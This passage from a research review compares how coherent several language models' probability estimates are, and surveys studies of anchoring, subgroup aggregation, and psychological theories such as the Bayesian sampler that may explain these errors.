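2. Average the three gaps for each item, square the result, and take the mean over all items.
3. Subtract a third of the noise, because averaging three answers removes only two thirds of it. The square root of what remains is the persistent gap.

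For GLM 5.3, the mean square in step 2 was about 0.106. Noise accounted for 0.094 of it, leaving 0.012, and the square root of that gives a persistent gap of 0.11. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mean square was about 0.162 and noise accounted for about 0.083, leaving 0.079 and a persistent gap of 0.28.

| Model | Average gap, points | Average gap, log-odds | Persistent gap, log-odds (95% interval) | Average direction | Correlation of gap with error |
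|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 | 0.55 |
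| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 | 0.40 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent to within 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had clear persistent gaps. DeepSeek's gap came from a few items where it was consistently wrong, while its answers to most items fit together almost exactly. The estimates of persistent gaps are based on only 57 items, so the intervals are wide, and the test can't rule out sizable gaps for Grok or GLM.

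When items about sources or faults stated every number, the models had almost no trouble with them. On the verbal items about faults, six of the seven models had average gaps of 0.11 or less, so having to interpret words wasn't the main difficulty. The largest gaps, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from the verbal items with linked claims.

The probabilities of the hidden states nearly always added up to about 1, even though each came from a separate call. The median deviation was 2 points or less for every model, and correcting it made little difference to the gaps. In the trivia tests, by contrast, the totals were 5.9 and 9.56. One reason may be that the hidden-state prompts listed all the possible states and gave evidence for judging them, whereas the trivia prompts mentioned a single answer.

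The models also did well on the battery items, which asked about cause and effect. In one item, technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the newer line, which lasted longer anyway. About 60% of the slow-charged batteries kept most of their capacity, but if every battery had been charged slowly, only 53% would have done so. The models' direct answers to such questions almost always matched their own answers about the separate lines. DeepSeek and GLM each made one error on another item, giving the observed rate instead.

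More reasoning didn't lead to more coherent answers. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens. Because those models also differ from the others in training, Potash compared the three wordings of each item as well. A model's answers were neither more nor less coherent for the wording on which it reasoned most. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high made its population estimates more repeatable, but the median mismatch rose from 12.0% to 13.4%.

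### Do the gaps come from equal shares?

Potash found that the persistent gaps were mostly specific to individual items, with little shared direction, and suggests that they come from each model's training rather than a common rule of thumb. But a common tendency to treat the possibilities as equally likely would also produce gaps that differ from item to item. In the textile plant example, treating the newspaper as equally likely to be careful or careless would lower the calculated answer from 0.307 towards 0.244, the plain average of 0.114 and 0.374. In an item where the newspaper is probably careful, the same tendency would raise the calculated answer.

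Such gaps would be small. If a weight w on equal shares applied to all five answers, the calculated answer would differ from the direct one by:

w × (1 − w) × (average of the cases − overall probability)

With w = 0.3, that is 0.21 × (0.244 − 0.307), or about −1.3 percentage points. The probabilities of "careful" and "careless" would still add up to 1, so a model could do well on this test even if it is partition dependent.

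The largest gaps need another explanation, because a shared bias should have pushed all the models in the same direction on the same items. On the verbal items with linked claims, Gemini's direct answers were on average 0.32 lower than the calculated ones, while DeepSeek's were 0.19 higher. DeepSeek's gap is in the direction expected of a model that overestimates conjunctions, as people often do, but Gemini's is in the opposite direction.

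Within every model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the average error was two to five times as large as when it was below 0.1. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

The gap doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. Where Gemini's gaps were large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer was usually closer. Across all items, the calculated answer was closer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

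### Subgroups and the macro fallacy

Calculating an estimate from parts seems to work better when the parts are groups of people. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) divided a population in two, then divided each half again, and so on. They asked models for estimates about each subgroup and combined these, weighted by subgroup size, into an estimate for the whole population. By the law of total probability, the result should be the same however finely they divide the population, but they found widespread violations, including in the leading models.

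In a more detailed study, Wolf and colleagues had models answer as members of particular subgroups. Estimates built from finer subgroups were often closer to data from real people than the models' direct estimates for the whole population, a pattern they call the macro fallacy. For example, a model might say that 60% of adults support a policy, but answer 40%, 50%, 55% and 65% when adults are split into four equal groups. Those answers average 52.5%, so if a survey found 54%, the average would be closer than the direct estimate. The group answers would then reflect information that the direct estimate leaves out.

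Adding up subgroup estimates improved accuracy for the populations in Cook County, and the noise reduction from averaging over more calls doesn't seem to be the main reason. On a set of tracts held back for such comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.20. Asking about each tract 12 times and averaging the answers barely helped, but adding up the estimates for each tract's block groups reduced the typical error to a factor of 1.14.

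Subgroup answers can also be poor estimates of the subgroups themselves. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) simulated 30 subgroups with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The simulated answers were no closer to the subgroups' real answers than the national figures were. They did contain some information about how the subgroups differ, with correlations of 0.54 for one model and 0.83 for the other, but these correlations may have been higher because the chosen subgroups differed widely. If a model's answers for all the subgroups are too high by the same amount, their average will be too high, so the macro fallacy can't be a general rule.

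The advantage of subgroups may depend on where the information comes from. In Potash's items, the prompt contains everything the model needs, whichever question it gets. But a question about young women in cities may lead the model to use information from its training data that it wouldn't use for a question about adults in general. This is closer to unpacking in support theory, where a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind, than to partition dependence. Partition dependence would move the estimates towards equal shares, whose size depends only on the number of options listed, and there is no reason to expect that to bring them closer to survey data.

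## Does a number in the prompt pull the estimate towards it?

A number in the prompt often pulls a model's estimate towards it, as it does with people. This effect, called anchoring, ranges from none to almost complete copying of the number, partly because researchers have tested it in very different ways. Nearly all the evidence concerns quantities, such as the number of fjords in Norway. Only a few small experiments have tested anchoring when the answer is a probability.

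### When is it wrong to follow a number?

If a forecasting model sees that a prediction market gives an event a 70% chance, it should usually move towards 70%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the market price as the most powerful single input for such questions. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the price was more accurate than a model's own forecasts on heavily traded markets, but a weighted average that gave the model about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. With those weights, a model whose own estimate is 40% should answer about 60% after seeing a price of 70%. On another set of questions, where the model was the better forecaster, including the price did not improve accuracy.

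Moving towards a number is clearly an error only if the number carries no information, like the output of a random-number generator. A fair test has three other requirements:

- The model must not know the answer. If it does, it can give that answer whatever number it sees, and the test will miss anchoring that would appear on harder questions.
- Each question needs a version with a high number and a version with a low one. If researchers add only one number, the extra sentence could be what changes the answer.
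- Each question also needs a version with no number. Suppose the estimates average 40 after the low number and 60 after the high one. If the average without a number is 50, both numbers pull equally, but if it is 59, nearly all the effect comes from the low one.

### Comparison questions and stray numbers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first states whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number and then makes its own estimate, as in the classic experiment with people. For example, it states whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords before estimating how many there are. In the other 40, the prompt only includes an unrelated number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight.

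The researchers asked most questions 100 times in each condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the estimates after the high and low numbers differed by more than chance would explain and the anchoring index was above 0.4. They put the usual index for people at 0.4 to 0.6. They counted a question with a stray number as anchored if the answers with and without the number differed by a statistically significant amount and by more than 20% on average. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

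| Model | Average index | Anchored by comparison | Anchored by stray number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |

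The two reasoning models had the lowest totals, but DeepSeek-R1 did only slightly better than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. When two smaller models were told to set out a standard for judging the question before answering, the share of anchored questions fell from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Telling them just to think carefully didn't help either model.

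These percentages are rough, because under both measures an estimate can count as anchored even if it moves away from the anchor. The stray numbers also had no high and low versions, so that part of the test may partly measure how easily an extra sentence changes an answer. The percentages can also understate anchoring. A model with an index of 0.35 on every comparison question would score 0%, even though its estimates always shifted by about a third of the distance between the anchors.

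The larger effect of comparison questions on the bigger models may be partly reasonable. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have chosen that number for a reason, whereas a number from a slot machine is unrelated to any fact about pelicans.

### Measuring the whole distribution

A number in the prompt can change a model's token probabilities without changing its most likely answer. Suppose a model gives "30%" a probability of 0.7 and "40%" a probability of 0.3, for an average of 33%. If a higher number in the prompt shifts 0.1 of the probability from "30%" to "40%", the average rises to 34%, but the most likely answer is still "30%".

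To detect such shifts, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) calculated the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%" in six small open models, including GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. The questions closely followed the wheel-of-fortune experiment but asked about other groups of countries. One asked what percentage of United Nations members are in Asia. Each prompt mentioned either 10 or 65.

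The high anchor usually raised the average answer. The typical difference was about 7 percentage points, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original experiment with people. The comparison is loose because the people answered one question and the models answered five different ones. Most shifts were still positive when Valencia-Clavijo replaced 10 and 65 with other pairs 55 points apart, so the models weren't just reproducing a famous example.

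Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor itself contributed by removing parts of the prompt in all 16 possible combinations. The resulting scores often didn't match the shifts in the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, for instance, the high anchor raised the estimates but usually had a lower contribution score than the low anchor. These results may not conflict, because the score averages the anchor's effect on the log-probabilities of all 101 answers. It therefore measures whether the anchor makes those answers more likely in general, not whether it favors the higher ones.

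### Tracing the pull inside the network

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a stricter control to find which parts of a model carry the effect. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible values and put an irrelevant slot-machine result at the start. The control prompt kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens, so any difference in the model's response to the two prompts must come from the number, not from the extra sentence.

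All four models' estimates moved towards the number in the prompt, whether it was low or high. The gap between their average answers after low and high numbers was about 25% of the range of options for Qwen2.5-7B and 34% for the version trained to follow instructions. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 8% and 9%.

The researchers then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections in the network that accounts for most of the effect. They ranked connections by how strongly each seemed to affect the choice between the correct option and the anchor. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt but replaced the activity outside the top-ranked connections with activity from the run that included the number. If the model still behaved as it did without the number, the top-ranked connections accounted for most of the anchor's effect.

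About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. This suggests that each model has one process that pulls estimates in either direction. But a circuit found in one version of a model didn't always work in the other. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B accounted for 92% of the effect in that model, while the top 5% from the instruction-trained version accounted for only 29%. A method that reduces anchoring in one version might therefore fail after further training.

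The layers where the effect appears also vary between models. Huang and colleagues examined ten anchored questions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the anchor mattered only in the first half of the network, so they described anchoring as shallow. Owusu and colleagues also found the effect in Llama's early layers, but in Qwen they found it in the middle and later layers.

### The same number from two sources

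Jhang tested whether models distinguish between useless and useful numbers. Each of 50 factual questions was paired with a number, which was the true value either multiplied or divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source, and another left the number out.

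Jhang calculated the anchoring index from logarithms, so that it measures ratios instead of differences:

index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

Suppose the true value is 600, so the two numbers are 900 and 400. A model that answers 620 after the high number and 580 after the low one has an index of 0.067/0.811, or about 0.08.

When the numbers in the prompt were random, the average index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, which ran without reasoning. In the example, a model with that index would answer about 860 after the high number if it answered 400 after the low one. Qwen3-8B therefore copied the numbers almost completely, and its index was well above the usual range for people. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

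GPT-6.1 Sol may have known the answers, so its low figure doesn't show that it resists anchoring. Thirty of the 50 questions came from SynAnchors, which was meant to contain questions that models couldn't answer from memory. In Jhang's preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash still knew too many answers, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed this check, and neither showed a statistically significant effect of the random numbers. Their results are better evidence of resistance, though they don't rule out a small effect.

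The comparison between sources is also harder to interpret if a model can already answer the question accurately. A model that can't should follow the reliable source and ignore the random number. Otherwise it should ignore both, because the supposedly reliable source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5. A small difference between the two conditions could therefore mean either that the model can't distinguish good sources from bad ones or that it can answer accurately without them.

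The response format mattered too. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

### Why the results conflict

An early study, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023), found no anchoring in GPT-3. The task was to estimate the length of strings of 40 to 60 random symbols, chosen so that GPT-3 couldn't answer from memory. The prompt was computer code that first set a variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). GPT-3's average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In another version, the code first gave the length of a short or long example string, and the averages were 45.8 and 42.0, a shift away from the anchor.

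By contrast, Lou and Sun found a consistent effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared answers after high and low hints, and only 11 of the 162 differences went against the hints. According to Jhang, the effect persisted when they told the models to reason step by step or to ignore the hints.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Only anchoring moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's. The items came from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which compares answers to the same question with and without a preceding comparison question that contains an anchor.

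| Study | Models | Where the number came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaki and colleagues | GPT-3 | A variable or an example in code | No pull, or a shift away |
| Lou and Sun | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | A hint | 151 of 162 differences in the direction of the hints |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 models, two with reasoning | A comparison question or stray number | 22% to 61% of questions anchored |
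| Valencia-Clavijo | Six small open models | A wheel or similar, then a comparison | Usually a pull, typical index 0.13 |
| Owusu and colleagues | Two versions each of Qwen and Llama | A slot machine | A pull in all four |
| Kraishan | Seven models, some with reasoning | A comparison question | A pull, no smaller with more reasoning |
| Jhang | Five models, one at two settings | A random-number generator, then a comparison | Index from near 0 to 0.95 |

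The biggest difference is probably how the number relates to the question. In the first version of Shaki and colleagues' test, the variable had no connection to the string. Huang and colleagues cite a 1996 study showing that unconnected numbers can anchor people, but Onuki and colleagues found no effect when they showed a number by itself. The pull may therefore be less reliable without a connection. Lou and Sun's hints were closely related to the question. Huang and colleagues describe them as facts and expert opinions, so it may well be reasonable for a model to follow them. Stronger models could therefore keep following hints while getting better at ignoring random numbers.

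Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not their own answers were right. Large models may seem less prone to anchoring on factual questions simply because they are more confident about the facts.

The answer format can also hide the effect. Owusu and colleagues varied the number of answer options and measured how often low numbers lowered a model's average answer and high numbers raised it. For the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, both happened on 66% of questions with nine options but on only 2% of questions with two.

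The disagreement about reasoning is harder to settle. Kraishan tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on and off, which is a cleaner comparison than Huang and colleagues made. But Kraishan used only five anchoring questions, and GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning, even when it was allowed more than 8,000. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five questions, although that could be chance.

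### When the answer is a probability

Jhang also ran a pilot in which the answer was a probability. GPT-4o-mini had to combine the success rates of two groups into an overall probability, and the prompt included an irrelevant high or low number. When the model gave five weighted estimates, their average was 3.3 percentage points higher after the high number than after the low one. With a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the difference was 0.9 points. Each condition had only four problems, so both differences could be due to chance.

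Models may also repeat a relevant number instead of working out the answer. Suppose 10% of parts are faulty, and a test flags 90% of the faulty parts and 10% of the sound ones. A flagged part then has a 50% chance of being faulty, but a model might answer 90%. In a larger experiment with four models, Jhang found that 31% of responses to such problems repeated a percentage from the problem. When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, fewer than 2% of responses did, but the average error rose by about 7 percentage points. The smaller scales may only have hidden the copying, since a model can't write "90" on a scale that ends at 13. When Jhang converted all the answers to percentages and counted those close to a percentage from the problem, the scale made no clear difference.

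The way a scale is numbered also affects people's answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. The negative numbers made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the quality being rated, not just its absence. People may therefore have been interpreting the question reasonably rather than anchoring on the numbers.

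Models seem to strongly favor certain numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models how confident they were in their answers to test questions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of cases, although it was right in only 79% of those. The models still preferred round numbers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 73.

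Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale to 60, telling the models that 60 now meant no confidence. The answers stayed near the top, as they should if the models were as confident as before, because 95 on the old scale corresponds to 98 on the new one. Dai and Wang, however, see this as a failure to adapt. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than ratings on the standard scale, perhaps because the shorter scale leaves less room for the round numbers that models tend to give.

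Example numbers in the instructions seem to have little effect on a model's estimate. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) used a prompt that gave 0.4 and 0.7 as examples of how to report confidence. Changing these numbers barely affected the confidence that models stated. One reason may be that the examples only show the format and are unrelated to the question.

A model's own earlier answer could also act as an anchor. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), models built on their own answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by about 3 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. Confidence on factual and technical questions was already close to 100%, which left little room for an increase.

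Warning models about anchoring didn't change the accuracy of their forecasts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tested 38 prompts on 100 forecasting questions with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts were an average of 12 points from 50% with the warning and 13 points without it. The researchers hadn't planted any misleading numbers, so the study doesn't show whether a warning would help a model ignore one.

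Forecasts made with a market price in the prompt can't show whether a model is anchoring, since the price is useful information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model that can see the price may copy it, which makes any comparison with the market circular. Researchers could separate anchoring from sensible use of the price by adapting Jhang's design to forecasts. They would present the same high or low percentage as a market price in some prompts and as a random number in others, and also ask each question with no number.

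## What could cause these errors in a language model?

Several explanations predict that separate probabilities will add up to more than 100%, so researchers need finer details to tell the explanations apart. Two of the best developed come from research on people and assume that a person has coherent probabilities in mind, but something distorts each one before the person states it.

### Misread memories

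Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people judge how likely something is by counting examples in memory. To judge the chance of rain, someone goes through the days they remember and counts the rainy ones. For each day there is a small probability d of a misreading, which turns a rainy day into a dry one or the reverse. If a proportion p of the days were rainy, the count includes the rainy days read correctly and the dry days misread as rainy:

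average judgment = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With 40 rainy days out of 100 and d = 0.1, the person counts 36 of the rainy days and 6 of the dry ones as rainy, and answers 42%. The random misreadings don't cancel out, because there are more dry days than rainy ones to misread. For events with a probability above 50%, the same process lowers the answer.

This pull towards 50% reproduces the human pattern in the probabilistic identities and also produces subadditivity. When people judge n exclusive parts separately, the total exceeds their judgment of the whole by (n − 1)d on average, because d is added once for each part but only once for the whole.

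### A cautious estimate from a few samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, arrive at the same averages without any misreading. They suggest that people recall or imagine a small number of cases, N, but don't take the result at face value. Someone who imagines a single throw at a coconut and hits it shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. The theory represents this caution by adding β imaginary hits and β imaginary misses to the sample. (Formally, the person starts from a Beta(β, β) prior and reports the mean of the updated distribution.) With S hits, the answer is (S + β)/(N + 2β). Since S is Np on average:

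average judgment = (Np + β) / (N + 2β)

This equals Costello and Watts's formula when d = β/(N + 2β), because 1 − 2d is then N/(N + 2β).

If N = 10 and β = 1, and four equally likely possibilities cover everything, each has p = 0.25 and an average judgment of 3.5/12, or 0.29. The four judgments then add up to 1.17. The negation of any one possibility has p = 0.75 and an average judgment of 8.5/12, or 0.71, so the judgments for an event and its negation still add up to 1. Misread memories give the same numbers if d is 1/12.

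Both formulas keep average answers in the right order, so "A and B" can't come out higher than A on average. Individual answers vary, and "A and B" will sometimes come out higher by chance, but Costello and Watts show that this should happen at most half the time. Both theories can explain larger effects by treating combinations as harder to judge. A later version of Costello and Watts's theory assumes more misreadings for combinations, and the Bayesian sampler allows for fewer samples. Suppose A has a probability of 5% and "A and B" has 3%. With ten samples for A and four for the combination, the Bayesian sampler's average answers are 12.5% and 18.7%.

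The same assumption predicts that the error should disappear when both statements are likely. For example, if one statement has a probability of 80% and the combination has a probability of 75%, the average answers are 75% and 67%, which is the right order. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b overrated combinations in Jhang's separate questions, but they should not do so for such pairs. Jhang's results can't test this prediction because each likely statement was paired with a less likely one.

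The two theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose a tenth of all days are icy, a tenth are frosty, and 80% of frosty days are icy. With d = 0.1, someone who misreads memories counts 18% of days as frosty, though half of those weren't. Their average answer for the chance of ice on a frosty day then drops to about 43%. The Bayesian sampler treats this question like any other, and its average answer is 74%. Zhu and colleagues asked people about icy and frosty days, among other things, and found that the sampler fit their average answers better. There is no comparable result for language models. Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask about conditional probabilities, and although GPT-5 answered "if" questions, Imannezhad and colleagues leave conditional reasoning to future work.

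Variation between repeated answers is further evidence about the cause. In Costello and Watts's original theory, people count everything in memory, and their answers vary equally for all events. In the Bayesian sampler with N = 10 and β = 1, the standard deviation is 13 percentage points for an event at 50% and 6 for one at 5%. Models' answers also vary most near 50%. However, people's answers would show the same pattern if they misread a small sample of memories rather than all of them, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data don't clearly favor either theory.

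With those values of N and β, no answer can be lower than 1/12, or about 8%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% for the truck-driving birdwatcher, which would need at least 48 samples with β = 1. If the strongest models work like this at all, the pull towards 50% must be weak.

### Does next-word training amount to Bayesian inference?

A model that answers immediately with a number doesn't obviously recall or imagine any cases. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler anyway, because they think that learning to predict the next word leads to something similar. Their argument runs as follows:

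1. Training teaches a model to compute the probability of the next word, given the text so far.
2. Suppose the order of the words doesn't affect their joint probability, a condition called exchangeability. By a theorem of de Finetti's, the model's predictions then have the same form as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity θ: p(next word | text) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | text) dθ. The model behaves as if it worked out from the text how likely each value of θ is, and then averaged its predictions over those values.
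3. When the text is a question about an event, θ is the event's underlying probability and the next word is the answer. Suppose the model reports truthfully, so that it writes "0.3" if θ is 0.3.
4. At temperature 0, the model then writes the most likely value of θ, the mode. Suppose this is close to the mean, which is what the Bayesian sampler reports.

Word order matters in English, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that exchangeability may not hold for tokens, but they suggest that it is a useful approximation at the level of meaning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested an easier case, where the order of the data doesn't matter, as with patients in a drug trial. If a model has seen data on 50 patients and invents a few more before making a prediction, the prediction shouldn't change on average, because the invented patients add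 no information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all broke this rule in some settings, with predictions that drifted over long invented sequences but not over short ones. Any Bayesian inference these models do is therefore approximate at best, though drift over long sequences may matter little when the answer is a single number.

Step 4 is a bigger problem. If 3 out of 10 samples are hits and β = 1, the mean is 33%, but the mode is 30%, the same as the raw proportion. Replacing the mean with the mode therefore removes the pull towards 50% that the argument is meant to explain. With smaller values of β, the mode is further from 50% than the raw proportion. Averaging many answers at temperature 1 would avoid this problem, because the average of many draws is close to the mean.

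Bayesian inference also doesn't produce incoherence by itself. A consistent Bayesian's starting assumptions, or priors, about related events would be compatible with each other. The Bayesian sampler is incoherent because it uses the same prior, centered on 50%, for every question, even when it estimates the probabilities of four mutually exclusive possibilities one at a time. Predicting the next word doesn't require such a prior.

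One possible cause is the training text. Zhu and colleagues used data on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in a large collection of British English, and on the probabilities people attach to them. The best-fitting distribution had β = 0.27, which means that probabilities near 0 and 1 are more common than those in the middle. But they considered only symmetrical distributions, so they assumed the center was at 50% and did not infer it from the English data.

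### What if the answer is always 50%?

Answering 0.5 to every question also produces the human pattern, because the identities then equal 0.5 or 1, depending on how many extra plus terms they have. The Bayesian sampler gives these answers when N = 0. Zhu and Griffiths reply that people and models rarely give one fixed answer, and that their answers vary even when the same question is repeated.

The models' average answers differed between events, so the models were responding to the events. Zhu and Griffiths couldn't have plotted how variability changes with the average if those averages had all been the same. Variation in the answers isn't enough to show this, because random answers that ignored the event would vary too. It also isn't enough that the identities come to less than 0.5 and 1, because a model that always answers 0.2 would give 0.2 and 0.4, and its balanced identities would come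 to zero. The identities don't measure how strongly the models responded to the events.

### One set of probabilities, or none?

A model's separate answers might not come from a single set of probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related future events, either in separate chats or in a single chat. They looked for three kinds of Dutch book, including the kind that arises when a model assigns different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. With separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and kind. With a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

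Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a persistent common representation to apply them to. The results are weaker evidence for the missing representation than for the ability to apply the rules, because random variation around coherent probabilities would also create Dutch books between chats, and a model could remove them if it could see its earlier answers.

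Random variation doesn't explain all the errors, though, because four of the seven models in Potash's test had persistent gaps. A general pull towards 50% doesn't explain those gaps well either. For every model except GLM 5.3, a shared lean in one direction accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent gap. When DeepSeek V4-Pro's two routes to an answer clearly disagreed, its errors were larger in judging the hidden fact, such as whether a source was careful, than in judging what followed from it. This looks more like misjudging particular pieces of evidence than applying the same distortion to every number.

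Some errors may come from too little computation. Filbry and colleagues also invented worlds with eight types of protein and gave models all the probabilities they needed to identify a sample from test results. Without reasoning, the newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they were almost exact, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. Because the worlds were new, the models couldn't have copied these errors from earlier discussions of the same problems.

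Zhu and Griffiths' instructions ruled out any written reasoning, which may explain part of what they found. But reasoning doesn't prevent all such errors. gpt-oss-120b made conjunction errors while reasoning, and in Potash's tests longer reasoning wasn't associated with more coherence.

### Imitation and later training

The remaining explanations don't require the model to have coherent probabilities. The table lists their predictions alongside those of the two theories from psychology. The predictions are for separate questions unless noted otherwise.

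| Explanation | Event plus its negation | "A and B" compared with A, on average | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading or sampling, equal for all questions | 100% | Never higher | Conditional probabilities |
| Misreading or sampling, worse for combinations | 100% | Higher if both are unlikely | Combinations of likely statements |
| Imitation of people | About 100% | Higher where people make the error | Unfamiliar questions |
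| Round numbers | A few points off, either way | A few points off, either way | An unusual answer scale |
| Contrast between options | No clear prediction | Higher only if the question shows both | Separate and joint questions |
| Suggestibility, equal for all claims | Above 100% | Never higher | An event and its negation in separate calls |

The most obvious possible cause is imitation, because models learn from text by people who make these errors. A model could repeat the errors without anything like human memory or sampling. But the same text also contains textbook solutions, and models outperform the average writer at many tasks, so imitation alone doesn't explain which human mistakes remain after training. In Zhu and Griffiths's tests, the larger models were more coherent, although they were presumably better at predicting what people write.

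Models also make these errors on new questions, so they can't just be repeating answers to problems they have seen. Jev got an edited Linda problem wrong after getting the original right, and two open models made the error with characters that Jhang had just invented. If these errors come from imitation, the models must have learned a general habit, such as rating a description by how well it fits the person.

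Comparing models before and after fine-tuning can help locate the cause. Developers first pretrain a base model on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases, including anchoring and framing.

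Models built on the same base model had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same instruction data. The researchers found the same with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases. However, the biases often did not show until after instruction training. One score for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5. Pretraining therefore seems to determine which biases instruction training will bring out.

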